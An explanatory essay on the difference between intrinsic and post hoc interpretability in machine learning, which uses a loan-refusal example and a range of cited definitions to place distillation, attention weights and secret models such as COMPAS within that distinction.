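# Intrinsic and post hoc interpretability, and where distillation falls between them

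## Models, predictions and explanations

Interpretability research tries to work out why a machine learning model gives the outputs it does. A machine learning model is a procedure, fitted by a computer to past examples, that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Some models are short enough to read. Others, including the neural networks behind current AI systems, consist of millions or billions of numbers, and even their developers cannot tell what most of those numbers do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this difficulty to the fact that developers specify the learning process but not what the network learns.

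Researchers have responded in two ways. One is to build or constrain the model so that people can understand it from its own form, which is called intrinsic interpretability. The other is to train the model without that aim and apply a separate method to it after training, which is called post hoc interpretability. Researchers define these terms differently, and some methods don't fit clearly into either category. Lending is a convenient example because lenders usually have to give a reason when they turn someone down.

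### One lender, two models

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default (fail to repay). It knows each applicant's yearly income, total debt, and number of late payments in the past two years. These inputs are the model's features. Three are enough for this example, but real loan files have more. One record in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) includes an annual income of 82,400 and a debt-to-income ratio of 6.9, along with length of employment, past bankruptcies and recent credit inquiries.

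The lender's first model is a rule list. A clerk reads it from the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If debt is more than half of yearly income, predict default.
2. Otherwise, if there are three or more late payments, predict default.
3. Otherwise, predict repayment.

Algorithms do find lists as short as this one in data. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example with three rules that use a person's age, sex and number of past offences to predict arrest within two years.

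The second model is a large neural network that takes the same three features. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes such networks as layers of connected nodes, or neurons, in which each connection has a strength called a weight. In the lender's network, every neuron in the first layer multiplies the three features by three weights, adds the results to a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

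output = max(0, w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + w₃ × late payments + b)

The neurons in the second layer do the same with the outputs of the first, and a final neuron turns their outputs into a probability of default. With 1,000 neurons in each of the two layers, the network has 3,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, a little over a million. The lender can print every weight, but none of them represents "too much debt", because the effect of debt on the answer spreads through all 1,000 neurons in the first layer and then through the million connections to the second.

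### Training and testing

The lender builds either model from old loans whose outcome it already knows. That outcome, default or repayment, is the label. Training is the search for rules or weights that bring the predictions close to the labels. An algorithm builds the rule list by comparing possible conditions and cut-offs. The network starts with arbitrary weights. Its training algorithm runs past loans through it, measures the error against the labels and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats these steps many times.

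A model could do well on the old loans just by memorising them, so the lender holds some back from training and uses them as test data. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used a public set of 32,581 loan applications, each with eleven features and a label. They trained on 26,064 of them and tested on the other 6,517. About 78% of the borrowers had repaid, so a model that predicts repayment for everybody would be about 78% accurate without identifying any of the risky ones. Pratama and Tseng therefore replaced accuracy with measures of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones.

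Even with a sound test score, a model can be right for a bad reason. The *Introduction* to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. This flaw did not lower its test score, presumably because the test photographs had the same snow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, attributes the demand for interpretability to this kind of mismatch, where test scores fail to capture what people care about once the model is in use.

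### Two ways to answer an applicant

An applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $26,000 and has made two late payments. Both models predict default. The lender refuses the loan, and she asks why.

The lender reads the rule list from the top. The applicant's debt is 65% of her income, so the first rule applies and the lender stops there, without considering her late payments. The reason the lender gives her is the calculation itself, so no second method is involved. Rudin points out that this can also work for rule-based models much longer than three lines. If a model refuses loans on any one of several hundred combinations of conditions, showing the applicant one combination that she meets is enough to explain the refusal.

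She cannot always learn from the rule that fired what would reverse the refusal. If she had made three late payments, the first rule would still have fired, and paying off her debt would only have moved her to the second rule, which would also have refused her. The rule that fired is a true account of the decision, but she needs the rest of the list to plan her next application.

The network returns a probability of default of 0.81. Retracing its million multiplications would reproduce that number but wouldn't give anyone a usable reason for it. So the lender runs a second procedure on the finished network. A crude one changes one feature at a time and records the output. Suppose the probability falls from 0.81 to 0.78 with no late payments, and to 0.30 with the late payments restored and the debt cut to $10,000. The lender concludes that debt drove the refusal. This evidence is useful, but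 it depends on two changes that somebody chose. A different size of change, or a change to both features at once, might have led to a different conclusion.

Lipton associates reading the model with the question "how does the model work?" and applying a method afterwards with "what else can the model tell me?" The second question is looser, and an answer to it can be informative without describing the model's mechanism.

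### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the lender's second procedure is a bad one. The network relied on debt, but the lender writes to tell the applicant that the problem was her late payments. She has no reason to doubt this, since she did pay late twice and lenders commonly dislike that. She spends the next two years paying every bill on time, but she still owes $26,000 when she applies again, and the lender refuses her again.

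An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can sound sensible without being faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. They also reject testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Anyone who could judge faithfulness that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

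This can happen without anyone lying. People with heavy debts often pay late too, so a summary based on late payments could match most of the network's refusals without identifying what the network used. Rudin gives a more serious example, in which a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history and may never use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an explanation such as "because they are black" could match many of the model's predictions and still be false about the model.

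Pratama and Tseng found a convincing but false explanation in a loan system they built. They trained a complex model, used two standard methods to estimate how far each feature had pushed a prediction up or down, and had a small language model put the estimates into prose. For one applicant, who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000, the system predicted a 94% chance of default. The size of the loan had by far the largest estimated effect, but the language model's fluent paragraph omitted it. The paragraph instead attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and loan purpose, all of which the estimates had scored as lowering the risk. This single case can't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng also checked the prose only against the estimates, which could themselves be wrong about the model.

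US lending rules come close to requiring faithfulness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) states in its official commentary on refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons a lender discloses must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB's sample refusal form, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, has separate boxes for excessive obligations in relation to income and for delinquent credit obligations. A lender that ticks the nearest box breaches the requirement if it did not use that factor, so the letter about late payments would be a breach.

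An unfaithful explanation is easy to detect for the rule list but hard to detect for the network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

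### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A network can refuse a loan applicant because of her debt even if debt doesn't cause people to default. Much confusion about explanations comes from mixing up claims about the network with claims about borrowers. Rudin uses "explanation" only for an account of how a model works.

Lipton illustrates the gap by retelling a medical case in which a model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthma did lower the model's predicted risk, and patients with asthma had died less often in the records, but that was because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated these patients less aggressively because of their low risk scores would have removed the reason their risk was low.

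The kind of explanation someone needs depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two problems by comparing two versions of a method that divides credit for a prediction among the features. One version credits only features that the model uses. The other also credits features that are correlated with them in the data. In one trial, this second version gave body mass index some of the credit for the predictions of a mortality model that had never received it as an input.

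For the first problem, they trained a simple model on real loans, ranked each applicant's features using each version, and set the top features one after another to their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the version that credits only the features the model uses. This result is almost guaranteed, since changing an input that a model ignores cannot change its output, but a refused applicant needs to know which features affect the prediction. For the second problem, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew the right answer in advance. The version that shares credit among correlated features recovered more of the 40. A biologist looking for relevant genes has no particular interest in which of several correlated genes one model happened to use.

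The refused applicant is in the first position, and the CFPB's commentary treats her that way. If a lender's scoring system marked her down for the age of her car, the lender has to disclose that, even if she can't see what an old car has to do with unpaid loans.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave out some of what a refused applicant wants to know. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a record of earlier default had almost no direct influence on the complex model's predictions. The lender's own loan grade had a large influence, and by their account it already reflected the applicant's credit history. A refusal letter that listed the grade but left out the earlier default would describe the model correctly and, as they note, could still mislead her about the decision.

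### A third route

The lender can also start with the network and end with something like the rule list, through a procedure called distillation. It first trains the network, the teacher, and then trains a small readable model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's answers. Researchers disagree about whether distillation is intrinsic or post hoc, because people can read the student directly, but the student is a second model made from one that was already finished.

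The disagreement matters because the lender could use the student in two ways. It could keep deciding loans with the network and give applicants the student's rules as the reasons, or it could replace the network with the student. If it keeps the network, does a student that gives the same answers also reveal the reasons behind them? If it switches to the student, would it have done as well to train a readable model on the old loans from the start, and how much accuracy, if any, does it lose by insisting on a readable model? The answers depend on what makes a method intrinsic or post hoc, whether a model is unreadable because it is complex or because its owner keeps it secret, and how far anyone can trust an explanation produced after training. And if a mixture of the two approaches works better than either alone, does that strengthen the case for readable models or the case for explaining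 the black box?

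## How intrinsic and post hoc interpretability are told apart

Almost all researchers would agree that the lender's three-line rule list is intrinsically interpretable and that changing the network's inputs one at a time is a post hoc method. They disagree about cases like the student model distilled from the network, largely because they use different tests. No standard formal test exists, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes it as an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable.

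### Restricting complexity, or analysing afterwards

In *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter from an earlier edition of his textbook, Molnar calls interpretability intrinsic when it comes from restricting a model's complexity, and post hoc when it comes from methods that analyse the model after training. His intrinsic examples are short decision trees and sparse linear models. A decision tree takes each case through a branching series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the prediction. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. It is sparse if only a few coefficients differ from zero.

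His post hoc example is permutation importance. To find out how much a model relies on applicants' late-payment figures, the lender shuffles those figures among its test applicants and measures how much the model's error rises.

A model can have both intrinsic and post hoc interpretability, or neither, because the first depends on the model's restricted complexity and the second on whether people analyse it after training. Molnar points out that permutation importance, a post hoc method, also works on decision trees, which are intrinsically interpretable. A huge network that nobody has analysed has neither kind of interpretability.

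In *Methods Overview*, from the third edition, Molnar now bases the distinction on the learning algorithm. An algorithm gives interpretability "by design" if it searches only among interpretable models. Ordinary linear regression qualifies because it can only return linear models. It qualifies whether it has five inputs or five thousand, so Molnar separately grades how much of the resulting model people can understand: the entire model, parts of it, or single predictions. In a regression with hundreds of features, people can still read each coefficient individually. He would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, if he used the term at all.

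Molnar also shows that reading a model and analysing it can produce the same number. Suppose a linear model of default risk has a coefficient of 0.3 for late payments, the applicant has two, and the average applicant has 0.5. Multiplying her value by the coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives

0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45

This is simple arithmetic on the model's own parts, and it is also her Shapley value for late payments. People usually class Shapley values, which divide credit among features, as post hoc.

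"Afterwards" is ambiguous too. Molnar takes it to mean after training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, take it to mean after deployment, and use "post hoc" for methods that people can apply retroactively, for instance once a model already in use has caused harm. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, rely less on timing. They call an interpretation post hoc if it needs a secondary technique whose sole purpose is interpretation. They class importance scores for trees as post hoc, even though some of those scores work only on trees. It is hard to say how much extra work counts as a secondary technique. Molnar illustrates the unclear boundary with logistic regression, a standard readable model whose coefficients most people can interpret only after converting them into odds ratios.

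### Lipton's levels of transparency

Lipton contrasts post hoc explanation with transparency, and divides transparency into three levels. One level is simulatability, which a model has if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, though he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

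Trees complicate this, because the number of questions in a tree can grow much faster than the number needed to classify any one case. A balanced tree with 10,000 leaves contains 9,999 questions, but each applicant answers at most 14 of them. A clerk could process an application in a minute or two without understanding how the tree classifies applicants in general. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore have two versions, one based on the size of the whole model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction.

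Lipton's next level is decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs fails this requirement, however simple its arithmetic. He warns against relying too much on decomposability, since a coefficient can look meaningful and still depend on which other inputs are in the model. For example, a linear model might link vaccination with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

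Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges on a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts readable models by these levels, but it now defines algorithmic transparency as requiring the mathematical process from input to output to be open to scrutiny. The lender's network, with every weight printed out, would arguably meet that definition but not Lipton's.

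Because a model can be transparent at one level but not at another, Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable as classes. A deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also says the division between transparency and post hoc explanation "is not absolute", since some post hoc techniques are meant to show what a model's parameters do, which he regards as an aim of transparency.

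### Rudin's constrained models and imitations

Rudin says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the domain. The constraint might be sparsity, a requirement that the model add up separate contributions, or a physical law. She thinks no all-purpose definition is possible, because a constraint that helps in one field may be pointless in another. For example, using few inputs makes a loan model easier to read, but using few pixels makes no sense for an image classifier.

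Constraints also vary in strength. Rudin's spectrum runs from fully transparent models, where people understand how all the variables work together, to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise whenever one particular variable rises. The lender could train its million-weight network so that more debt never lowered the predicted risk. The network would then be on the spectrum but still far from readable.

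Rudin criticises the use of "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that such a model can never be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original and nobody would need the original. Her argument holds if "faithful" means computing the same thing in the same way. Her example of race and arrest predictions illustrates that matching the outputs is not enough to make a model faithful in this sense.

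A harder problem for this test is that many post hoc methods don't build a second model. Rudin discusses counterfactual explanations, which give a small change that would have reversed a decision, such as a loan applicant having $1,000 less debt. If the lender's network approves the application with that change, the explanation is true of the network. It is incomplete, and Rudin argues that it is inadequate for high-stakes decisions, but it isn't a second model that might misrepresent the first.

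### Two paradigms

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) define the two approaches partly by what their followers believe. In the intrinsic paradigm, developers make the explanation part of the model's architecture. Its followers believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. In the post hoc paradigm, explanation comes after training. Its followers believe that black boxes can be explained, though it may be very hard, and that unconstrained models will be useful for more purposes.

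Madsen and colleagues compare the debate over intrinsic and post hoc interpretability with the seventeenth-century dispute over whether light is a particle or a wave, and look for new paradigms that might escape the debate. Their account explains well why the debate has lasted. Much of industry wants general-purpose models off the shelf and thinks about explanation later, so a researcher who wants to be useful now has a reason to work on post hoc methods, whatever the merits of intrinsically interpretable models.

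Beliefs about whether black boxes can be explained are less useful for classifying a particular model or method. An analyst can compute permutation importance on a small tree without holding any such belief, and the definitions work well enough without them. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) uses definitions that leave them out, in which intrinsic interpretability concerns the design of a model and post hoc interpretability concerns analysis applied to an existing one.

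Classifying whole models by their design can also mislead, because developers often constrain only part of a model to be interpretable. A decision tree is readable throughout, but many neural networks labeled intrinsically interpretable have only one readable layer, on top of layers that nobody can follow.

### Readable parts on the path to the output

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models with readable components and proposes a test based on causal necessity. Under this test, a method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the critical path of the computation, so that modifying them directly alters the model's output. For example, editing the debt threshold in the lender's rule list changes its decisions, but editing the description of the network in a refusal letter doesn't change what the network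 does.

Anyone with access to the model can run this test, and it rules out explanations that merely accompany a prediction. But it doesn't show how much of the output depends on the readable part. Some models pass their predictions through named concepts but also let information flow through an unlabelled side channel, which improves performance. Gao and colleagues class these hybrids as intrinsic designs that give up some of the correspondence between explanation and computation. A loan model that took 5% of its score from a readable debt measure and 95% from a side channel would presumably pass the test as well.

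Being on the path can't be sufficient either, because every weight in the lender's network is on it, and changing any weight alters the output at least slightly for at least some applicants. The test works only after someone has established which components are interpretable, and that requires a standard like Lipton's or Rudin's.

### The five conditions from Guide Labs

Guide Labs, whose language model Steerling-8B uses named concepts, gives a more detailed definition. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets five conditions for "inherent interpretability". The conditions apply to an attribution, which divides credit for an output among parts of the input or among concepts inside the model.

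Suppose a language model choosing its next word gives "goal" a score of 6. The attribution splits this score into 3.5 from a concept labelled "sports", 1.5 from one labelled "ambition", and 1 from an unnamed remainder.

Nativeness requires the credited variables to take part in the computation that produces the output. Here the model must reach 6 by adding those three contributions. Detecting "sports" in the model's internal numbers with a separate classifier would not be enough, because the model might never use that information.

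Agreement requires the attribution to predict what happens when somebody changes one of those variables. Switching off "sports" should lower the score by 3.5. A researcher can run the altered model and check that

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. If the score is a plain sum of contributions, the two changes match exactly.

A test that alters a model or its input is valid only if the altered version resembles something from training. If researchers replace a word with a blank that never appeared in training, the score may change more because the input is unfamiliar than because the word was important. Training the model on texts with some words masked out avoids this. When researchers alter a concept, they keep its value within its normal range.

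Interpretation requires the human description to be accurate. The "sports" variable might also carry hidden information about gender, a problem researchers call leakage. Switching the variable off would still lower the score by 3.5, so agreement would hold, but the label "sports" would be incomplete.

Coverage requires the named variables to account for at least a set share of the prediction, and requires the rest to be reported. In the example they account for five-sixths, which would pass an 80% threshold but fail a 90% one.

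Separating these conditions lets a critic say exactly what is wrong with an explanation. The definition is narrower than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs describe it as a targeted guarantee for particular questions, and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. Whoever calls a model "inherently interpretable" also chooses the tolerance, the threshold and the permitted changes, so the label means little until those choices are public. The five conditions also don't limit size. Guide Labs has a library of more than 33,000 concepts, and nobody could follow a sum of that many contributions by hand, even if every concept were labeled perfectly.

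### Hard cases

These tests conflict most on attention weights. In the older language models where attention began, a recurrent network reads a sentence and produces a list of numbers for each word. The attention mechanism multiplies each list by a weight and adds the results, and the model bases its prediction on the total. People often read a large weight as a sign that the word mattered.

The table applies each test to attention weights and four other cases. Some judgments are the researchers' own, such as Molnar's on permutation importance and Lipton's on large trees. The others come from applying the researchers' definitions, and a few are debatable.

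| Test | Tree with 10,000 leaves | Linear model with 5,000 inputs | Permutation importance on a small tree | Attention weights | Small tree distilled from a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted complexity (Molnar) | Not as a whole; single predictions readable | Not as a whole; single coefficients readable | Post hoc method, intrinsic model | Post hoc | Post hoc |
| Transparency (Lipton) | One prediction simulatable, whole tree not | Not simulatable; decomposable if inputs have clear meanings | Post hoc method, transparent model | Partly decomposable at most | Transparent tree, post hoc account of the network |
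| Constrained form (Rudin) | Depends on its use in the domain | Additive, but not sparse | Neither; a summary of predictions | Not readable: where the network looks, not what it does | An imitation, so post hoc |
| Design paradigm (Madsen, 2024) | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Intrinsic, but doubtful | Post hoc |
| Computation path (Gao) | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Intrinsic | Post hoc, unless the tree decides |
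| Five conditions (Guide Labs) | Can pass for "which conditions applied?" | Can pass if inputs have clear meanings | Native, but may fail validity | Native, but the usual label may be wrong | Fails nativeness, unless the tree decides |

For the large tree and the large linear model, the tests that involve a human reader give different results from those that involve only design or computation. Both models have a readable form by design, and every part of each can affect the output, but no person could take in either one whole. Rudin's position on the tree is flexible, because a very large logical model can still give each applicant a short and accurate reason. A regulator who wanted to know how the lender treats young applicants in general would learn much less from the tree.

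The tests nearly agree on permutation importance. Rudin's definition fits it worst, because shuffling a column doesn't produce a model that imitates anything. Her proposed name for many so-called explanations, "summaries of predictions", suits it better. Validity is the only Guide Labs condition in doubt. The tree does use the shuffled inputs, but shuffling can pair an applicant's income and debt in a combination unlike any in the training data.

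The tests split on attention because what a weight does differs from what people take it to mean. The weight multiplies a list of numbers on the way to the prediction, so it passes the path test. But the recurrent network may already have mixed information from several words into each list, so a large weight on the list for "not" doesn't establish that the word "not" mattered. Tests that consider only design or computation miss this error, which the interpretation condition from Guide Labs is meant to catch.

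By the same test, the distilled tree is intrinsically interpretable if it makes the decisions itself, and a post hoc explanation if the network makes them. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) puts surrogates in a separate category, as inherently interpretable models that approximately explain a more complex one. This describes the tree accurately but doesn't settle whether people should trust it as an account of the network.

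### Interpretability as a claim to verify

Jacovi and Goldberg also use attention as their example when they warn against accepting the intrinsic label without evidence. Researchers had called attention inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified", and that explanations from models said to have it should face the same faithfulness tests as post hoc explanations.

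They also want researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match that reasoning. They suggest measuring how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. This is persuasive for neural networks but seems too pessimistic for the lender's rule list, where the explanation can be the complete calculation.

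Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a way to check the claim. The person making it must break the model into parts, state what each part does and give evidence for each statement. They call this structural coverage. The person must then do the same for how the parts combine, which they call compositional coverage. They applied the whole procedure to PREDICT, a heart-disease risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. The model has 12 predictors and 3 interactions between them. Their explanation has 12 statements about single predictors, 4 about groups of predictors, and 1 about how everything combines.

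The two kinds of coverage help in assessing the large linear model. With 10,000 inputs, it is easy to state what each coefficient does, but hard to say anything useful about the combination beyond "they all add up" unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, such as medications or lab results. Merry and colleagues therefore think such a model would most likely fail. Dense neural networks fail at smaller sizes because nothing marks where one part ends and another begins. Even a network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and 1 output has 336 connections, so there are 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible subsets to search for meaningful parts.

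Their treatment of trees looks too generous. They count decision trees as meeting the criterion because exactly one path applies to any case. But with 10,000 leaves, "exactly one of these 10,000 paths applies" explains about as little as "these 10,000 inputs add up". Both models meet the formal requirement and fail only because the explanation must also be understandable to its audience and serve its purpose. The criterion organises the argument and puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim, but applying it still requires a judgement about the audience.

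### Opacity depends on the observer

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) place models on a spectrum of opaqueness and argue that a model's position depends on who is looking at it. ("Ante-hoc" is another word for intrinsic.) A model that is clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a patient or a loan applicant. They separate transparency, which is access to understandable workings, from the understanding a person reaches by reasoning about those workings. A very large decision tree is transparent in this sense but no longer interpretable, though extracting a few short rules from it can restore its interpretability.

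People can misread even a small decision tree. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people looked at a drawing of a tree and had to name its most important feature. They tended to pick the one at the top, which isn't necessarily right. They made this mistake even though the drawing showed the whole model accurately. *GFGE* (2026) addresses this problem by defining the interpretability of a model separately from the interpretability of an explanation, and notes that even an intrinsically interpretable model needs somebody to communicate the relevant result.

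A definition of interpretability can depend on the observer. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) includes a user's ability to predict a model's outputs correctly among its conditions. By itself, this condition would count a model as interpretable even if someone had merely got used to it, so the definition adds others, including that the model's variables have the same meaning in the model as they do for its users.

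If the observer matters this much, it matters much less whether an explanation came before or after training. Sokol and Vogt propose asking instead where the information in the explanation came from. An explanation is endogenous if it is extracted directly from the model and expressed in the model's own features, and exogenous if it relies on a separate model or a different representation of the data. For example, a program might compare two neighbouring leaves of a decision tree and show an applicant which answer would have moved her from one to the other. The program runs long after training, but its output is still guaranteed to be true of the tree. A rule taken from a surrogate model has no such guarantee, however early the surrogate was trained.

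### Models, methods and uses

Much of the disagreement comes from applying "intrinsic" and "post hoc" to different things. Simulatability, decomposability, restricted complexity and constrained form are criteria for classifying a model, and how far a model meets them depends on the reader. Molnar's "by design" and Lipton's algorithmic transparency are criteria for classifying the procedure that produced the model.

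Timing, the need for a secondary technique, and Sokol and Vogt's question about the source of the information are all criteria for classifying a method. That classification can stay the same whatever model the method is applied to, so a post hoc method can be used on an intrinsically interpretable model without contradiction.

The remaining tests classify how a model is used. In Rudin's test, an imitation of another model is an explanation only because somebody offers it to explain that model. The result of Gao and colleagues' path test depends on which output the readable part is meant to explain, although they present the test as a way to classify methods. Whether a model meets the five conditions from Guide Labs also depends on the question being asked.

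Distillation is hard to classify because it involves a model, a method and a use. The student is a readable model if it is a small tree, but fitting it to a finished network in order to explain that network is a post hoc method. A lender could use the tree to decide loans, in which case the rule in an applicant's refusal letter is the rule that produced the decision. If the lender uses the network instead, the same rule is a hypothesis about how the network decided, and it could be wrong.

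## How complexity and secrecy make a model hard to interpret

If the lender kept its rule list secret, the refused applicant would know no more about the three rules than about the network's million weights, even though anyone with access to the rules could read them in seconds. Rudin calls a function a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary, meaning that a company owns it and keeps it secret. Some models are both too complicated to comprehend and proprietary.

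Rudin points out that when a complicated model is published, people at least know which variables it uses and what form it takes, and they can try to analyse its parts. If a model is simple but proprietary, outsiders may not even be able to submit a case and see the output.

| | Open | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A published rule list or points score. Anyone can read it. | COMPAS, a US score for predicting arrests, on Rudin's account. Its owner can read it and outsiders can't. |
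| Complex | Open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone can experiment on them and nobody can read them whole. | Commercial language models that customers reach only through an interface. The developer can experiment on the inside, while customers see only inputs and outputs. |

Few models fit a cell perfectly. For instance, the developer of an open-weight model may keep its training data private, so "open" usually means open only in some respects.

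Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, separates three sources of opacity. Two roughly match Rudin's: deliberate secrecy by companies or governments, and a mismatch between how machine learning works at scale and how people reason. The third is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill. If the lender published its rule list as a computer program, most applicants couldn't read it. They could ask someone who can, but no expert could read the network for them. This kind of opacity depends much more on the reader than on the model, which is perhaps why Rudin leaves it out. It matters a great deal in law, where the person owed an explanation is rarely a programmer.

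### Where complexity comes from

A model can be hard to follow because it has many parts, because its inputs interact, or because the inputs mean nothing to a person. Size alone is the least troublesome of these, although it gets most of the attention. People can still read each coefficient of a very long linear model separately.

Interactions take that convenience away. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the earlier example, removing the applicant's late payments lowered the network's probability of default by 0.03, and cutting her debt lowered it by 0.51. If these effects simply added up, making both changes would give

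0.81 − 0.03 − 0.51 = 0.27

Suppose the network returns 0.05 instead. The extra fall of 0.22 comes from changing both features together. Her late payments hardly matter while her debt is high, but once she has paid it down, removing them lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.05, so no single number describes the effect of late payments in this network.

The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of inputs. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the lender's three features form 3 pairs, the eleven features in the loan data that Pratama and Tseng used form 55, and 130 inputs form 8,385 pairs and 357,760 groups of three. A designer can forbid all but a few interactions in advance, but ordinary network training doesn't restrict them.

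Even a tiny model fails Lipton's test of decomposability if its inputs have no meaning. Rudin contrasts tables of meaningful facts, such as age or income, with raw data such as pixels and sound files. A person can have an opinion about whether debt should count against a loan applicant, but not about how the brightness of pixel 5,031 should affect a prediction. Lending data can have the same problem. Suppose a lender buys a column called "score 14" from a data broker, and its training algorithm finds the rule "if score 14 is below 2.3, predict default". The rule is short, but it explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what score 14 measures.

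Suppose a lender doesn't know what a column of data from a broker measures. If the column came from a large network, the broker may not know either, and the problem is complexity. If the broker knows but won't tell, the problem is secrecy, even though it looks like complexity to the lender.

### What an owner can withhold

A model's owner can withhold its weights or rules, its code, its training data, and the list of inputs it uses. Without the weights or rules, outsiders cannot read the model, though they may still be able to query it. The code matters because a program usually prepares the model's inputs and turns its output into an action. Someone with the lender's weights but not its code wouldn't know whether "income" meant monthly or yearly income, or what probability of default leads to a refusal.

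Training data is easier to overlook because a model can run without it, but the data is often the only way to find out why a model behaves strangely. Rudin describes a network for reading chest x-rays whose developers, Zech and colleagues, noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of x-ray machine and was not medical content. A hospital that bought the network without the images would have had a much harder time discovering this. According to Rudin, trusting an automated medical system also means trusting the whole database behind it, including how complete it is and how people processed it.

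The most basic form of secrecy is hiding which inputs a model uses. An applicant who doesn't know that the lender used her late payments can't notice that it counted one too many.

### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the standard example of a model that is secret but not especially complicated. US courts and parole boards use it to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested after release. Experts designed it without machine learning, using surveys and their own knowledge of the field. Its owner treats the formula as a trade secret, but Rudin concludes from the documentation that the model would be interpretable if the owner published it.

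Outsiders can establish little about how COMPAS works. Rudin hedges when describing it, writing that it "seems" to be nonlinear and does not "seem" to depend heavily on past criminal history. To investigate racial bias, journalists at ProPublica had to fit their own model to its scores, and Rudin disputes what they inferred from that model.

COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine the score with the seriousness of the charge themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who believed the score already covered the charge would give the charge too little weight. Publishing the formula would let anybody see that it leaves out the current charge.

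Mistakes in the inputs are another problem. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS, which people enter by hand from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, and the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that a form contains at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

So about 73% of forms would contain an error, and the average form would contain 1.3 of them. Rudin says only that more than one form in two would contain an error. At the same error rate, a form with three inputs would contain a mistake about 3% of the time, and the chance passes one half at 69 inputs. Rudin reports that a list of three rules predicts arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, so the extra inputs may add mistakes without improving accuracy.

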